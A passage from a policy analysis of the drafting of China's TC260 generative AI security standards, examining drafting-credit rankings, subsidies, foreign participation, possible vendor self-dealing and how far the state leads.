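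These payments make the lists harder to interpret. Companies have a reason to care about their rank, so a high rank probably means something. But they also have a reason to get onto the list, however little they contribute. Under Yunnan's rules, the 41st drafting unit can claim as much as the third. Rank may also reflect bargaining, since in Haidian the drafting units would agree among themselves how to divide the money.

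Haidian would pay only companies listed in the first three places of a standard's drafting credits. No company holds one of those places in any of the three 2025 standards, so none would qualify.

Still, the order isn't arbitrary, and it probably reflects each company's role in the project. The video platform Kuaishou is fourth in GB/T 45674, the annotation standard, and ninth in GB/T 45654. Topsec ranges from fifth in the training data standard to 37th in GB/T 45654. If size or prestige decided the order, a company would land in roughly the same place each time. Topsec's fifth place is modest evidence that it contributed something substantial to that standard, while its 37th place shows little more than that it took part.

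Drafting notes are better evidence of a company's contribution than its rank in the list of drafters. The notes for the cyber-range standard show that Qi An Xin, which was listed first, managed the project while another company wrote most of the text. Haidian asks applicants for the notes as well as the standard, so its officials don't rely on the foreword alone. But the drafters write the notes themselves, and the 2022 Measures require the notes to describe the drafting process but not each company's role in it.

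### Did TC260 shut Qi An Xin out?

The argument that Qi An Xin was excluded from drafting GB/T 45654 is based on the company's interest in the standard. The standard matters to its business, TC260 publicly called for drafters, and four competitors received drafting credits. On this argument, a company with so much at stake would surely have applied, so somebody must have turned it away.

Qi An Xin may have chosen not to help draft these documents. Drafting takes specialists' time, and a company that stays out can still read the finished text. Qi An Xin may also have preferred other TC260 projects, such as those the World Internet Conference credits it with. NSFOCUS and DBAPPSecurity have no credits in these documents either, so it is not unusual for a large security vendor to be missing.

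A defender of the exclusion theory could answer that open calls in China are often less open than they look. The US-China Business Council's *Standards Setting in China* reports that many opportunities to give input are invitation-only in practice. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Rühlig, 2021), which draws on a survey of and interviews with European companies in China, identifies nine obstacles, including high participation fees, limited access to technical leadership posts and informal limits on foreign companies' share of the votes.

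However, this evidence is about foreign companies. Rühlig's respondents said that influence takes standards expertise, good government contacts, a sound reputation, local research and a reasonable market share, among other things. Qi An Xin is a large Chinese company with a state-owned shareholder, many government customers and earlier TC260 experience, so it seems to have most of what the foreign companies lacked. It could still have been excluded, but there is no public evidence that it was.

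European companies are much more clearly absent from the drafting credits. SESEC found that none of the principal drafting organisations of TC260-003 was European. A few foreign companies raised objections or strong reservations about the text at the closed-door sessions before its release. SESEC saw the later call for drafters of the national standard, GB/T 45654, as an opportunity for foreign companies, but none of its 41 drafting units is European.

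The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China discussed opening TC260's membership to foreign companies with the committee's secretariat in January 2016, according to the chamber's *Meeting with National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee TC260* (2016). Ten years later, Siemens (China) and Microsoft (China) are members of WG9, the AI security working group, though membership does not by itself make a company a credited drafter.

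Foreign participation in China's national standards committees has declined slightly. According to SESEC's *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China's National Standardization Committees*, foreign-invested companies held 3,517 seats, or 6.0% of the total, at the end of 2023 and 3,333 seats, or 5.4%, in June 2025. These percentages imply that the total number of seats grew from about 59,000 to about 62,000. The figures cover every field from food to cars, so TC260 may differ.

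Companies without a drafting credit can still affect a standard's text. On 31 May 2024, two working groups of the European Chamber sent TC260 recommendations on inconsistencies and unclear passages in the draft annotation standard, as the chamber reported in *Information and Communication Technology Working Group and Cybersecurity Sub-Working Group Submitted Comments* (2024). The standard's foreword would not show these contributions even if TC260 adopted all of them.

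Many more organisations follow the committee's AI work than are credited in the forewords of its standards. WG9's meeting in Shanghai in May 2026 drew over 350 people from more than 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The longest of the four generative AI drafting lists has 41 names.

### Do security vendors write rules that sell their products?

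Security vendors helped draft GB/T 45654, which creates work that such vendors sell. This raises the suspicion that they wrote demand for their own products into the standard.

The standard creates demand for security work. Providers must build keyword lists and test banks and check for backdoors. They must also repeat the security assessment after every important model update, so the demand recurs. A model that runs on a phone or other device needs a security module that checks its outputs and keeps logs. Providers can do much of this themselves, but many will find it easier to buy from a vendor.

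Qi An Xin sells at least some of these services, including large-model security assessments. Its GPT-Guard is close to the input monitoring that providers need. It is unconfirmed whether the company also sells keyword lists or test banks designed for GB/T 45654.

The case for self-dealing is weaker. Only four of the security vendors compared earlier helped to draft GB/T 45654. More of the companies on its drafting list, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Kuaishou and DeepSeek, develop or offer AI services, and they would have to pay for any needless requirement. The basic demand also came from the government, whose Interim Measures on generative AI had already made security assessments compulsory. The standard also leaves the choice of tools open. A provider can filter training data with keywords, a classifier or human checks, and can do all of this in-house.

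Vendors could benefit from a single profitable clause without controlling the whole text. The best candidate is the backdoor testing requirement, which was added in the 2025 version, when Qihoo 360, Sangfor and Tianyi Security also joined the drafting list. The timing is consistent with vendor influence, but AI developers and public research institutes also have good reasons to worry about backdoors. Without knowing who proposed the clause, nobody can tell whether it was meant to generate sales or improve security.

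Helping to draft the standard probably gives a vendor only a small advantage once the text is public. The earliest participants had a head start of about four months before a preliminary draft came out in October 2023. The final national standard was public for six months before it took effect, which gave Qi An Xin time to adapt its products.

Drafters may keep an advantage in knowing why a clause says what it does and what might change next, though that knowledge also spreads. SESEC reported that at the April 2024 session on pilot trials, the annotation standard's lead drafter described plans to extend the standard to dataset creators and add requirements on where data comes from.

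The credit may be more useful than the early knowledge, since a company can show it to customers and local subsidy offices. Taking part may also bring technical benefits. *Participating in National Standard Development and Its Impact on the Innovation Performance* (Yang and Wang, 2025) used data on listed high-tech companies from 2010 to 2023 and found that taking part in national standards improves innovation. The effect is hard to isolate, because companies that already innovate more are probably more likely to get a place in a drafting group.

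Public institutes may have a greater conflict of interest than the vendors, because an institute that writes requirements and tests products has influence over vendors that no vendor on the list has over the institute. The Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, for example, both helps to draft the standards and certifies products such as GPT-Guard. Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade association, told a US congressional commission that bodies such as CESI often develop standards and also help to govern them.

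Companies everywhere try to write standards that suit them. *Global rivalry over leadership in ICT standardization* describes a long history of competition between large information technology companies, with geopolitics becoming a factor more recently. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* discusses attempts to influence the two largest international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. TC260 is therefore not unique in having vendors help write security standards.

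Drafting credits are also incomplete outside China. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body, develops the standards behind Wi-Fi. When individual members develop an IEEE standard, its opening pages usually name the members of the working group and the people who voted on the text, but not their employers. The foreword of a TC260 standard lists companies but not votes, and neither list shows who wrote a particular clause.

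### How far does the state lead?

Public institutions head all four generative AI drafting lists, and companies come further down. In GB/T 45654, the first company is Baidu, in seventh place. The January 2026 practice guide follows the same pattern. This order suggests that the state sets the direction and companies contribute technical knowledge.

Rank in the drafting lists is shaky evidence, but government guidelines on AI standards provide better evidence. The industry ministry, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Standardization Administration issued them jointly in June 2024, and they are available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The guidelines call for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones, and more than 1,000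 companies to help apply and promote the standards. They also call enterprises the "mainstay" of the effort, but the four state bodies decided how many standards China needed and on what subjects.

Scholarship on the wider system is consistent with this. Rühlig describes a reform that moved Chinese standardization from "state-controlled" to "state-centric". Companies and associations gained a tier of standards of their own, but industrial policy still strongly influences the direction of standardization. *China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, argues more bluntly that the reform that took effect in 2018 was meant to strengthen the state-centred system and was not a retreat from state control.

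Companies can apparently influence policy as well as give technical advice, which the word "expertise" doesn't convey. The evidence is the rule on registered foundation models, which the national standard dropped. The rule was a matter of policy because it decided which models companies could use, including foreign ones. Geopolitechs thinks regulators gave it up in response to criticism from the AI industry and many experts. If so, companies helped to overturn a choice that regulators had already made.

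This is the best evidence of company influence on a particular clause, and it doesn't come from the drafting lists. The critics may have included drafting units, but they could equally have worked through public comments, private meetings or the press, and some may have had no drafting credit. The episode also fits a version of the state-led account in which companies complain and regulators decide whether to give way, which seems about right for the generative AI standards.

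However, "the state" is not a single author. Breznitz and Murphree's *Technology standards in China* drew on more than 60 interviews from 2012 and concluded that China was "far from a single-minded strategic actor" in standards. It also found that bureaucratic infighting often undermined Chinese standards. The fieldwork is old, and the three 2025 standards show no obvious sign of such conflict. But each has a different institution at its head. This could reflect a friendly division of labour or a compromise between rivals, and the forewords would look the same either way.
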